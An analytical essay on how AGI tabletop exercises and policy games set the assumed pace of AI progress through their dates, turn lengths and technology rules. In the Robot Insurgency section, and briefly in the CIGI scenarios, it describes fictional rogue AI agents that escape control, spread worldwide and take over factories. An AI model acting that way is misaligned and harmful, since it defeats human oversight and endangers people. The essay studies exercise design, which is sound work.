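# How AGI tabletop exercises set the pace of AI capability

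## What an AGI tabletop exercise is and who controls what in it

An AGI tabletop exercise is a guided session in which a small group of people play decision-makers and talk through a future crisis caused by very advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Sessions last about two to five hours. The players may be current or former officials, AI researchers, executives or students. Afterwards, the organisers may publish an after-action report describing what happened and what they conclude. Usually someone other than the players invents the AI in the scenario, including when it arrives, how fast it improves and what harm it can do.

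Organisers do not agree on what counts as AGI. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs a long series of these exercises through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Its *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), on a game about relations between states, defines AGI as AI equivalent to humans "across most, if not all, domains". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the after-action report on one of the RAND exercises, notes that some people define AGI by its ability to do every intellectual task at human level or better, and others by its ability to climb rapidly to superhuman levels. Anyone who uses the second definition has assumed fast progress before play begins. Intelligence Rising, a game about competing AI developers, mostly uses the term "radically transformative AI" instead, which *Strategic insights from simulation gaming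 of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) ties to change on the scale of the industrial and agricultural revolutions.

Tabletop exercises are related to wargames. *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (The Conversation, 2025) describes a wargame as an exercise in which participants take on roles, usually in opposing teams, and make decisions as events unfold. The difference that matters for pace is that participants' decisions change what happens next in a wargame but need not in a tabletop exercise. The terms are used loosely, however, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games by size instead. The smallest are "decision games", which last an hour or two and in which participants' answers feed discussion but often don't affect the story. Tabletop exercises are larger, and full-scale wargames can last over a week and take a year to plan. On that scale,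 RAND's two-hour sessions are close to decision games, although RAND variously calls them exercises, games and simulations.

### One exercise from commission to report

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It is a convenient example because Smith and colleagues describe nearly every role in it.

The sponsor decides what an exercise is for. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* urges sponsors to tell designers what they hope to learn, because broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. RAND's centre initiated Robot Insurgency without an outside client and paid for it from RAND's own income and from gifts, including some made or recommended by Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy. RAND states that donors have no influence over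 its findings. The centre wanted to know which issues the players struggled to judge, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which playbooks (prepared response plans) needed to be written. It did not ask when AGI will arrive or how fast it will improve, and treated both as background.

A sponsor's influence on an exercise is easier to see when the sponsor strongly wants a particular result. In April 2026 the office of the US Army's principal cyber adviser brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on AI and cyber defence, though not on AGI. An outside group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, helped to design and moderate it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the aim was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. The scenario was an Indo-Pacific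 crisis in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. Anyone who accepts that premise is already likely to agree that the Army should adopt AI agents faster, as the Army hoped.

Scenario writers set the facts of the imagined world, called the scenario premises, which players have to accept. For Robot Insurgency, the writers used RAND's older "Day After" format and set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. Play opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The team emphasised loss of control over AI because of the potential size of the harm, but acknowledged that it is unclear how such a risk would emerge. The organisers also prepared the options that the players' fictional staffs presented to them. Between runs, they made small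 changes to the scenario and these options to sharpen the discussion.

A facilitator leads the session. In this exercise, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the players formed the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President in a crisis. A subject-matter expert briefed the players and answered their clarifying questions. Even an offhand answer from the expert about what the AI can reach may settle a capability that the script left open.

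The organisers then gave the players new information, known in gaming as an inject. A week had passed in the story, and the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking control of factories, with no known motive. The players received this inject regardless of what they had advised in the first turn. In larger exercises, a control team, or white cell, delivers injects and rules on outcomes. Robot Insurgency required no rulings, so a facilitator and a briefer could run it.

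The players, usually ten to 16 of them, decide what the events mean, which facts to ask for and what to recommend to the President. In the first turn, their advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Who plays therefore matters, and the mix varied a good deal between runs. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The third run had one official, and the fourth had only officials.

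Note-takers recorded what the players said and what their discussion implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then read the notes and picked out the issues that had determined decisions. RAND has since automated part of this step. For the 26 games behind its *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026), an internal AI tool synthesised the findings before a review for accuracy.

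By this stage, a premise can look like a finding. One takeaway from Robot Insurgency is that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The players concluded this because of how far the agents had already spread, which the writers had decided. Smith and colleagues say so in the same sentence as the takeaway, but a reader who remembers only the conclusion will mistake an assumption for evidence.

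### Who rules on outcomes

In exercises where players' choices have consequences, deciding what those consequences are is called adjudication. Free adjudication relies on an umpire's judgement, while rigid adjudication uses fixed rules, tables or dice. The Project on Nuclear Gaming, which studies deterrence, has used both on the same subject. Its SIGNAL board game runs on rules and yields better quantitative data, while a tabletop version for elite players relies on a control team and gives them more freedom to explore the scenario. The matrix games of the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University fall between the two. Players make structured arguments for their actions and have to justify them by their credibility and resources.

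A small game can combine fixed rules with the judgement of the person running it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, held a two-hour session in which three of its researchers played themselves with much stronger AI at their disposal. Kwa (2026), who designed and ran the game, described that AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For tasks whose results are easy to check, a fixed rule set the AI's success rate at 50% for tasks of 200 human hours and 80% for tasks of 40 hours. For tasks that are harder to check, Kwa decided how well the AI had done.

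Intelligence Rising has moved from free adjudication towards rules. In the early version, players could attempt anything and an expert facilitator narrated the results, according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The designers later codified the actors' powers and resources, the research open to them and how actions are resolved. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes a table scattered with cards and dice. The facilitator still decides much, including how a government's attempt to nationalise a company turns out and how safe an advanced AI is. The three people who facilitated the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review also helped to create the game and write the paper. They acknowledge that their double role means "pushing narratives in particular directions".

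### The three parts of capability pace

Capability pace covers when an AI capability arrives, how fast it improves, and how soon it changes military outcomes. Each of these is either fixed, meaning no player action can change it, or played, meaning it depends on what the players do. An exercise can fix one and leave another to play, so the question of who sets the pace often has more than one answer.

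Robot Insurgency fixes all three. The agents exist when play opens, the script sets their spread during the following week, and the second briefing has them undermining militaries as well as economies. Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, shows how strongly the military part can affect players' decisions. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* recounts that US intelligence discovers China has an advanced cyber AI, LING MAO, and that long-standing American access to Chinese networks starts to vanish as somebody patches the weaknesses at unprecedented speed. No player can test whether the patching works. In six sessions, many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the system or exploiting the remaining access while it lasted, and several spoke in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. The sessions show that these players were willing to escalate, but in response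 to a shift in military advantage that the scenario supplied.

In Intelligence Rising, the designers, the teams and the facilitator each control part of the game. The designers drew up a technology tree, a chart of which advances must come before others, and set each round to cover two years. The teams decide where to put their research effort, so their choices partly determine when radically transformative AI appears. The facilitator decides what a military threat or a cyber operation achieves, using the game's numerical scores for each team's power. In Kwa's game, the AI stays at the same capability level throughout the two simulated days, and there is no military component.

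Games offer their weakest evidence about military effects. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, by a designer of national security games, cautions that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. An umpire's ruling that an AI-run cyberattack has blinded an enemy is therefore an input to the players' next decision, even though it looks like a result.

### Four kinds of policy game

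What people can learn about pace from an exercise depends on the question it was designed to answer. In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four kinds of policy game, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

- **System exploration** games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may develop. They can answer the question: how do these people think the problem works?
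- **Alternative conditions** games compare decisions made in different circumstances. The question is whether a change in conditions changes what people decide, for instance whether officials act differently if AGI is one year away or ten.
- **Innovation** games look for options that break with the status quo. What else could a government do?
- **Evaluation** games judge players' actions against a standard. Did this team, or this plan, do well enough?

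No kind of game on this list can show how fast AI will really improve. An alternative conditions game is the most relevant, because its designer can vary the pace and see how the decisions change. RAND's Day After exercises are mostly system exploration, with some innovation in the search for new playbooks. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had different players but almost the same AI, so they cannot show how a slower AI would have changed the advice. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across larger numbers of runs, and perhaps across scenarios. Bartels argues in an essay on games in military education that innovation comes from playing a game many times over years, with different set-ups, roles and rules, and with a standing research staff between rounds.

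Intelligence Rising fits Bartels's scheme awkwardly. Every kind of game in the scheme collects data to inform policy, but Intelligence Rising's designers built it mainly to teach people about the risks of advanced AI. They also draw strategic lessons from it, which need to be read with that teaching purpose in mind.

### The main exercises

RAND has run a large series of these exercises, but the exact number is unclear. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs by October 2025, each on one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is 13 or 14 players a session, which agrees with RAND's usual range. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A later page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, gives the total as "hundreds" of simulations without breaking it down. Adding up the after-action reports does not give a reliable total, because they overlap.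 The economic report and RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control (2026) each cover 26 games, and both include runs of the same Business and Civil Society scenario.

The other long-running exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. According to its *About Us*, play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The endings alone don't show how much this result depends on the players' choices and how much on the designers' expectations about how quickly such a coder would lead to stronger AI.

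| Exercise and organiser | Purpose | Length | Runs | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day After AGI exercises, RAND | Find the issues, capabilities and playbooks that a crisis would demand | 2 hours | 52 by October 2025, by the count of Girven; later "hundreds" | Scenario writers |
| Intelligence Rising, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State | Teach the risks of advanced AI and explore possible futures | About 4 hours | 43 in the review by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Designers set the technology tree and round length; players direct research; the facilitator judges effects |
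| AI Futures Project exercise | Simulate the development of AGI | 4 hours | Over 30 | Designers set the starting date and level |
| METR game, run by Kwa | Learn how research would work with much stronger AI | 2 hours | One with three players, after two solo trials | The designer, who was also gamemaster |

Governments have started to help run these exercises, though so far on advanced AI rather than AGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and ministers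 had some leverage over its developer. In the second, they lost that leverage when a competitor appeared with equal capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run. The officials could debate how to deal with such a model, but the designers had already decided that a competitor would catch up and when it would do so.

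## How the opening scenario sets the date and level of capability

Scenario writers make their biggest decisions about pace before play starts, when they choose the date of the crisis, what AI can do by then, and how much else has changed. RAND applies the same timing rules across its Day After AGI exercises, so it is fairly easy to trace how these choices shape what players say.

### The Day After format

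RAND kept the exercises short and simple so that it could run them many times with different kinds of people. The 10 to 16 players need no preparation. Each exercise has two turns in two hours, so players get at most an hour for each stage of the crisis, including the briefing.

In the exercise Smith and colleagues describe, the first turn opens with intelligence reports and public information about a crisis already under way. After an expert's briefing, the facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. By the second turn the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the same steps. The facilitator ends by asking them to reconsider the advice they gave at the start.

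RAND writes the courses of action in advance, which saves time because a group with less than an hour can hardly draft policy options from nothing. The options also give players a strong hint about how serious the writers think the crisis is. Players can go beyond the list, and sometimes do, but they start from the writers' idea of a proportionate response.

### From nuclear crises to AGI

RAND developed the method in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson's *"The Day After..." Study* (1993) describes the original version, in which groups of six to 12 people acted as advisers to the US President and worked through three steps, writing him a decision memo at each one. On "The Day Of", they faced a critical change in the nuclear status quo. On "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The groups then went back to "The Day Before", months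 or years earlier, and considered which policies could make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

The researchers had considered a two-sided game in which one team played the United States and another played a new nuclear power. They rejected it partly because each game might unfold differently, which would make the players' strategies hard to compare. Running such games would also have left the researchers little time to observe. They settled for a fixed crisis so that they could compare the answers. Because they had picked the participants by hand, they did not claim that the results were statistically relevant, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

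The four scenarios in that study show how much the premise can influence advice. In two of them, the break-up of the Soviet arsenal and a nuclear war in South Asia, participants saw no immediate risk to vital American interests, and most leaned towards staying out. In the other two, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East and a nuclear attack on South Korea, the dominant view favoured military action. Because the researchers varied the scenario, they could avoid concluding from the Korean exercise alone that Washington's defence experts were generally ready to fight.

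RAND's AGI exercises use a fixed crisis, as the nuclear ones did, but differ in two ways that affect pace. In 1993, everyone in the room knew what a nuclear weapon does, and they were uncertain about who would get one and how those actors would behave. The writers could also start from a visible trend, the steady spread of nuclear technology. The writers of an AGI scenario have to invent the AI's capabilities as well as the crisis.

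The other difference is that "The Day Before" is now optional. RAND asks players in only some runs to "backcast", or work backwards to what could have prevented or softened the crisis. In the other runs, players may well say what they wish the government had built, but no step of the session covers the period when it could have done so.

### A crisis next year in today's world

RAND sets these exercises 12 to 18 months after the date of the session. It tells players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much by then, and that known vulnerabilities are about as bad as they are now. Scenario writers can make exceptions for particular facts.

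The horizon can be even shorter in practice. Smith and colleagues date the opening of Robot Insurgency to late 2025 or early 2026. The runs began in spring 2025, so those players faced a crisis less than a year away. The Day After method doesn't require such a near date. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts that in 1995 RAND used the method six times for a crisis between Iran and the United States set at the turn of the century, about five years ahead. But other organisations also choose near dates. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise for members of Congress in which an AI agent played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the scenario began in summer 2027.

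RAND's scenarios cover several levels of AI progress, depending on the problem the organisers want to give the players, but the date stays 12 to 18 months away. The choice of crisis therefore sets the rate of progress. A crisis that requires AI slightly better than today's implies modest progress, while one that requires autonomous agents that can take over factories implies a leap in about the same time. The implied rate also falls if RAND reuses a script after real AI has improved, since the fictional AI is then less far ahead. Sometimes the rate is part of the story, as in Two Moonshots, where, by Girven's account, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months.

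If a scenario advances the AI but leaves the rest of the world unchanged, attackers get next year's technology while defenders keep this year's. For example, an AI might find software flaws much faster than people can. If it spread over five or ten years, software companies could run similar systems on their own code before release, power companies could replace their weakest equipment, and governments could pass laws. Intelligence agencies would have time to learn what an AI-run attack looks like. Under RAND's rules, almost none of this has happened when play opens. The rules therefore create the gap between attack and defence that makes the shock large, and players who report that the country is unprepared are partly describing that gap.

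The missing years could also have made things worse. A society that has spent a decade adopting AI has more robots for an attacker to hijack and fewer people who remember how to run things by hand. So it would be wrong to call RAND's crises too severe, because their severity depends on whether defences keep up with adoption, which nobody in the exercise gets to examine.

### How far RAND's reasons answer the objection

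RAND's main argument is that governments will probably make AGI policy in crises. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made beforehand. Specific incidents will force it to respond, and it can at least plan for those. This is a good reason to rehearse crises, but a weaker reason to set them all next year. A government could just as well face an AGI crisis in 2035, when its tools, laws and economy would be different.

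The argument from uncertainty has a similar problem. If nobody knows when a capability will arrive or how strong it will be, an organiser can explore one possibility thoroughly, or try several and see which conclusions hold up. RAND varies the type of crisis a great deal, but it usually doesn't vary the date or the state of the surrounding world, which are the parts of the premise that bear most directly on pace.

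RAND says that the rapid improvement of AI has created a desire to explore what a crisis could look like soon, so a belief about pace helped determine the scenario's date. The near date also lets busy officials join a two-hour session without preparation, because they already know the world it is set in, although Smith and colleagues do not explicitly connect this advantage to the short horizon. A crisis in 2035 would require ten years of invented politics and technology, and players could dispute every invented fact. The near date avoids many small assumptions but requires a big one, that AI advances rapidly while everything else stays the same.

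A stress test meant to find gaps in a government's defences can reasonably assume that nobody will fix them in time. The results are less useful for deciding what to fix first, because that depends on how much time there is. If a dangerous AI is a year away, a government might sensibly spend its money on backup communications, but if it is ten years away, the government could rebuild the vulnerable systems instead.

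Readers can sort the findings by asking whether each recommendation would still make sense if the same AI arrived ten years later. Some clearly would. Shamir and colleagues report that officials in the European exercises that used the Day After method had no trustworthy way to assess a model's risks independently and had to rely on its developer. The scenario made this problem urgent, but a government without its own technical staff will have it however fast AI advances. By contrast, claims that a response would be too late or impossible depend heavily on the scenario's date and on how capable the AI already is when play opens.

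Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest running the same scenario again with better-protected infrastructure, or with players who can quickly analyse an attack and identify its source. Any change in the advice would show how much it had depended on the assumption that defences stay as they are. These reruns would not show how the advice depends on when the AI arrives.

### What the AI can already do in two RAND scenarios

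In AGI exercises, players usually have to accept a capability that is narrower and more specific than AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and started a pandemic, and several governments and non-state groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran this scenario ten times with 119 participants.

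Before the first turn of Viral Uplift, an AI has designed a new virus, someone has turned the design into a working pathogen, and the pathogen has spread between people well enough to cause a global outbreak. In reality, any of these steps could fail or take years. The premise also suggests that the success can be repeated, since other groups think it worth trying. The players' advice depended partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, which is a question about how much AI adds to what skilled biologists could already do. The outbreak could not settle that question, because it was a single fictional case in which AI had helped.

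The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would still be worthwhile if AI progresses more slowly than the scenario implies, because the same systems would help detect a natural outbreak. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The case for restricting models depends more on the scenario's premise, since it is stronger if AI really is what makes the weapon possible.

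Cyber Surprise assumes a different sort of capability, a Chinese system called LING MAO that patches networks at unprecedented speed. The scenario has no laboratories to slow progress, and China is well ahead. More importantly, China seems to have started using the system across its networks soon after obtaining it. Large organisations are usually slow to patch their software because patches can break things and need testing first. By leaving out that delay, the scenario cuts the time between a new capability and its military effect to almost zero.

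RAND researchers are more cautious when they write about AI and cyber operations outside a game. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) call the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-run cyberattacks unknown, but they urge policymakers to expect such attacks and set up a framework for making decisions about them. They write about attacks, while LING MAO's work is defensive, so the two do not contradict each other. But policymakers can write a framework for capabilities that emerge in any order, whereas the Cyber Surprise players have to respond to one that is already in use.

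### Several futures in one day

Organisers can also present the same participants with more than one level of AI capability. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. They discussed prepared scenarios rather than playing out a crisis turn by turn.

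Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), describe how the organisers built the scenarios. They began with five paths that AI capability could take up to 2030:

- **Stall:** AI is barely better than today's.
- **Plateau:** it improves a good deal and then slows.
- **Fast:** it keeps improving quickly but has not reached AGI.
- **Accelerating:** it reaches AGI, possibly because AI has taken over more of AI research.
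- **Exponential:** it reaches superintelligence.

They combined these five with two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one), then selected five scenarios from the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario for 2030 | Assumed AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 and easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
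| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but below AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
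| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The answers in the last column range from encouraging people to use AI to stopping anyone from building it. An exercise with only one of these scenarios would have produced only one of these answers, and the participants might have attributed it to their own judgement rather than to the scenario.

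AI Stall is particularly useful for thinking about pace because it holds capability almost constant while adoption continues. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call this assumption highly unrealistic, but include it to separate the effects of diffusion from those of better AI. By 2030 in this scenario, autonomous weapons are cheap and common, and AI helps attackers in cyberspace and bioterrorism more than it helps defenders, who have been slow to adopt it. Leading military powers pull further ahead of countries without AI, but the balance between the existing superpowers stays roughly the same. So, at least in their view, the years that RAND's rules leave out do not simply give defenders time to catch up. An AI-generated virus like the one in Viral Uplift would also fit in AI Stall, which includes novel bioweapons. This suggests that Viral Uplift depends less on AGI than its place in an AGI series implies.

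The scenarios with more capable AI also assume larger military effects. In Precarious Precipice, a country might suddenly learn to find and destroy an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles, which would undermine deterrence. In Hypercompetition, where AI is more capable, whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not. The workshop could explore what governments might do in such worlds, but the link between smarter AI and military dominance was an assumption written into the scenarios.

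The selection also leans towards fast progress, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge. They favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and people tend to neglect them. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare, given what is at stake. That is a fair argument for including extreme scenarios, but it is less clear why the workshop had none in which AI reaches roughly human level and stays there for a while. The organisers left it out because they expect AGI to turn into superintelligence almost at once, when developers run many copies at high speed. Participants who doubted this could say so, but they had no scenario in which to work through the alternative. A long period of roughly human-level AI may be the most important case for some governments to plan for, because they would have several years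 to deal with AGI.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat the date as adjustable. They write that moving it from 2030 to 2027 or 2035 would simply change how likely each level of capability is. It would also change how long everyone else had had to adapt, so superintelligence would arrive in a quite different world in 2035 than in 2027, even if the technology were the same.

### The Pentagon's games about future war

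Defence planners held exercises that assumed powerful new technology long before anyone ran one on AGI. In the 1990s, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, sponsored games and workshops on what was then called the Revolution in Military Affairs, the idea that information technology and precision weapons, used in new ways, would change how wars are fought. In a May 1994 memo, reprinted as *Marshall at the Revolution*, the office's director, Andrew Marshall, warned that the United States was neglecting major threats 20 to 30 years in the future.

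The clearest parallel with AGI exercises is the office's Future Warfare 20XX series, in which the United States and its allies fought a large rival modelled on a rising China. The series was reviewed for the office in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series Lessons Learned Report* by Vickers and Martinage (2001) of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. The designers assumed that the military revolution had "fully played out". They left the year as "20XX" to avoid what Vickers and Martinage call needless debate about when the imagined forces might exist.

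RAND's Day After exercises begin when a new capability has just arrived and hardly anyone has adjusted to it, while Net Assessment's 20XX games begin after both sides have had as long as they needed to build new forces and learn to use them. Neither covers the years in between, when one side has a few of the new weapons, nobody is sure how well they work, and the other side is trying to catch up. One advantage of writing "20XX" instead of a specific year is that nobody is likely to mistake it for a forecast.

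The 20XX teams on the American side often chose not to deploy an imagined ground unit built around stealthy ten-ton vehicles. They thought it added little to their other forces, was hard to supply and was too likely to be spotted by enemy sensors. A planner could learn something from this about how the forces might work together, but the designers had also decided how good the enemy's sensors were. If those sensors had been weaker, the same teams might have wanted the unit.

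In a foreword published by CSBA, Marshall suggested that future-oriented war games, along with field exercises and experimental units, might help to identify useful innovations. The organisers of Army After Next, the US Army's games about distant wars, described their first insights as suggestive rather than conclusive. Writers on military gaming also warned at the time that people could misuse a game to promote a weapons programme in a budget fight. The risk is greater when the designers have assumed that the weapon works.

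Net Assessment also wanted the games to produce ideas that the military could try out in reality. Blackwell (2000) reviewed the games and workshops of the 1990s for the office to suggest experiments with new military capabilities. The military can take a prototype vehicle to a test range to see whether real sensors detect it. Nobody can do the same with an AI that does not exist yet, but much of what players assume about the rest of an AGI crisis can be tested now. For example, a power company can find out in an afternoon whether it can run on its backup systems.

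## How turn length and technology rules set the rate of progress

When a turn ends, someone has to say how much time has passed and what AI can now do. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, a week passed and the script specified what AI could do. A game with more turns needs a standing rule for both. Its designers have to choose how much game time a turn covers, how many turns to play, and how much a player can do before AI reaches the next level.

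How often players can act can affect how fast AI progress seems to them. Suppose AI reaches a new level every two years. A government that can act once a month has 24 chances to respond before the next level arrives, while a government that can act once a year has two. Players in the second game will probably report that they couldn't keep up, even though AI improves at the same speed in both.

### Two years in half an hour

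Each round of Intelligence Rising covers two years. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces players to the game, a full game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each, so it spans eight to 12 years. In each round, a team takes two actions, at least one in public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. The team playing the US government therefore gets eight to 12 actions to deal with the entire development of transformative AI, or about one a year.

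Some of those actions fail. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and only a five or a six counts as a success. A team that tries to pass a law and fails has used half of its actions for two years.

The limit on actions makes attention scarcer than it is in real governments, which can negotiate with a rival, fund chip factories and regulate a company in the same month. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in the game usually react to problems instead of anticipating them, and that companies outpace governments in most games. The score for global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, tends to drop to two or three by the fourth turn, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. But the designers say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They based this on historical cases, such as the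 decades that regulators took to make cars safer. The assumption is reasonable, but the games can't confirm it because it is part of the rules.

Players also have little real time. In the first round, the slides give teams ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy, choose two actions and assign their researchers. Late in the game, the American and Chinese teams often try to negotiate but usually fail to reach a deal that satisfies both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this partly to time pressure. Some of that pressure comes from the imagined race, but players also have only minutes to settle what diplomats would have had up to two years to discuss.

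Turn length also determines which institutions matter. The US team faces an election every second turn, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling dice and considering the state of the country. A game usually has two or three elections, and a change of party often breaks the previous president's agreements. If AI progressed half as fast and nothing else changed, there would be twice as many elections before transformative AI arrived, and any agreement would have to survive all of them. A game that covers only a few months might not include an election.

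These numbers don't describe every edition of the game. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including a board game and an online one.

### Climbing the technology tree

After the first tabletop version, the designers simplified the technology tree into two lanes. One represents advances in language and in modelling the world, and the other represents reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments.

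The tree has four levels. Basic research at the fourth level leads to one of two systems that count as radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of separate AI systems that together can do almost any task.

Teams advance through the technology tree by doing research. Each turn, a team must assign all its AI talent, either to basic technologies or to the products and capabilities they unlock. On the first language level, for example, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Teams can use the extra talent for research in the next round, so progress compounds. Players notice this and spend many of their actions on recruitment. Alphabet opens research hubs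 in Europe and Africa, the US government gives visas to AI researchers, and Tencent sets up university scholarships.

Teams that recruit heavily and concentrate on basic research reach level four sooner, but on a chart like this, enough research always gets a team there. Players can't discover that language models stop improving at level two, or that transformative AI needs a third lane that nobody thought of.

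Facilitators can also speed up AI progress. They sometimes introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery by someone outside the teams, and they represent start-ups as sudden shocks. When a breakthrough is public, several companies can use it at once. In the 43 games, more than one team often develops transformative AI on the final turn. This may be because several companies really would finish close together, or because a facilitator gave every team the breakthrough they needed in time to finish the story. Readers would need to know how often and when facilitators stepped in to tell these explanations apart.

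The rules give players the least reason to slow down at the end of the session. No team in these games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost all of them and many players knew a good deal about AI safety. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people in a race won't stop, because safely developing transformative AI is one of the ways to win, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. A real company that delayed for six months would still exist afterwards. Some teams did pause earlier in the game, before reaching the most advanced systems, and this often led to better endings, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic.

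### A deliberate speed-up

In the first official version of Intelligence Rising, the designers made AI advances arrive sooner than their own median estimates. They wanted participants to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also chose the faster pace for convenience, because the world can stay fairly familiar if transformative AI arrives within a few turns. RAND gets the same convenience by setting its crises next year.

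Exaggerating the pace is fine for teaching. Flight simulators produce engine failures far more often than real engines do, but nobody uses a simulator to estimate how often engines fail. People are more likely to use an AI game to estimate how fast AI will progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed large changes in players' beliefs and found that the game made it normal to talk about transformative AI. If a player leaves expecting faster progress, the game has worked as its designers intended, but that expectation comes from the pace the designers chose rather than from evidence about AI.

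The designers later came to think that they had not exaggerated after all, writing in 2025 that, to their chagrin, the sped-up rate proved "surprisingly more accurate". A forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 gives this some support. Experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on all the questions about benchmarks and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025, so predicting faster progress than the typical forecaster did would generally have been more accurate over those years.

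Still, the claim is weaker than it sounds, because the designers were judging their own game and hadn't decided in advance how to score its predictions against what happened. Scoring them afterwards would be hard because the turn on which AI reaches each level depends on what the teams do, so the predictions vary between games. Someone looking back can easily remember just the games that resembled reality.

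The designers also had only the beginning of one real history to compare with the game. They built the technology tree in 2020 and judged it against events up to 2024, a period of four years, or two turns in a game that lasts four to six turns. The comparison can't show whether the later levels, where transformative AI appears and most of the dangerous events happen, come at roughly the right speed.

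Some details also turned out differently. The game concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but small start-ups built many of the most innovative systems. The designers expected AI products to become hugely popular but did not anticipate ChatGPT. These differences don't show that the game's rate of progress was wrong. It may well have been more accurate than the designers' median estimates up to 2024, but that is a much weaker claim than that the game's pace is accurate.

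### A forecast in place of a technology tree

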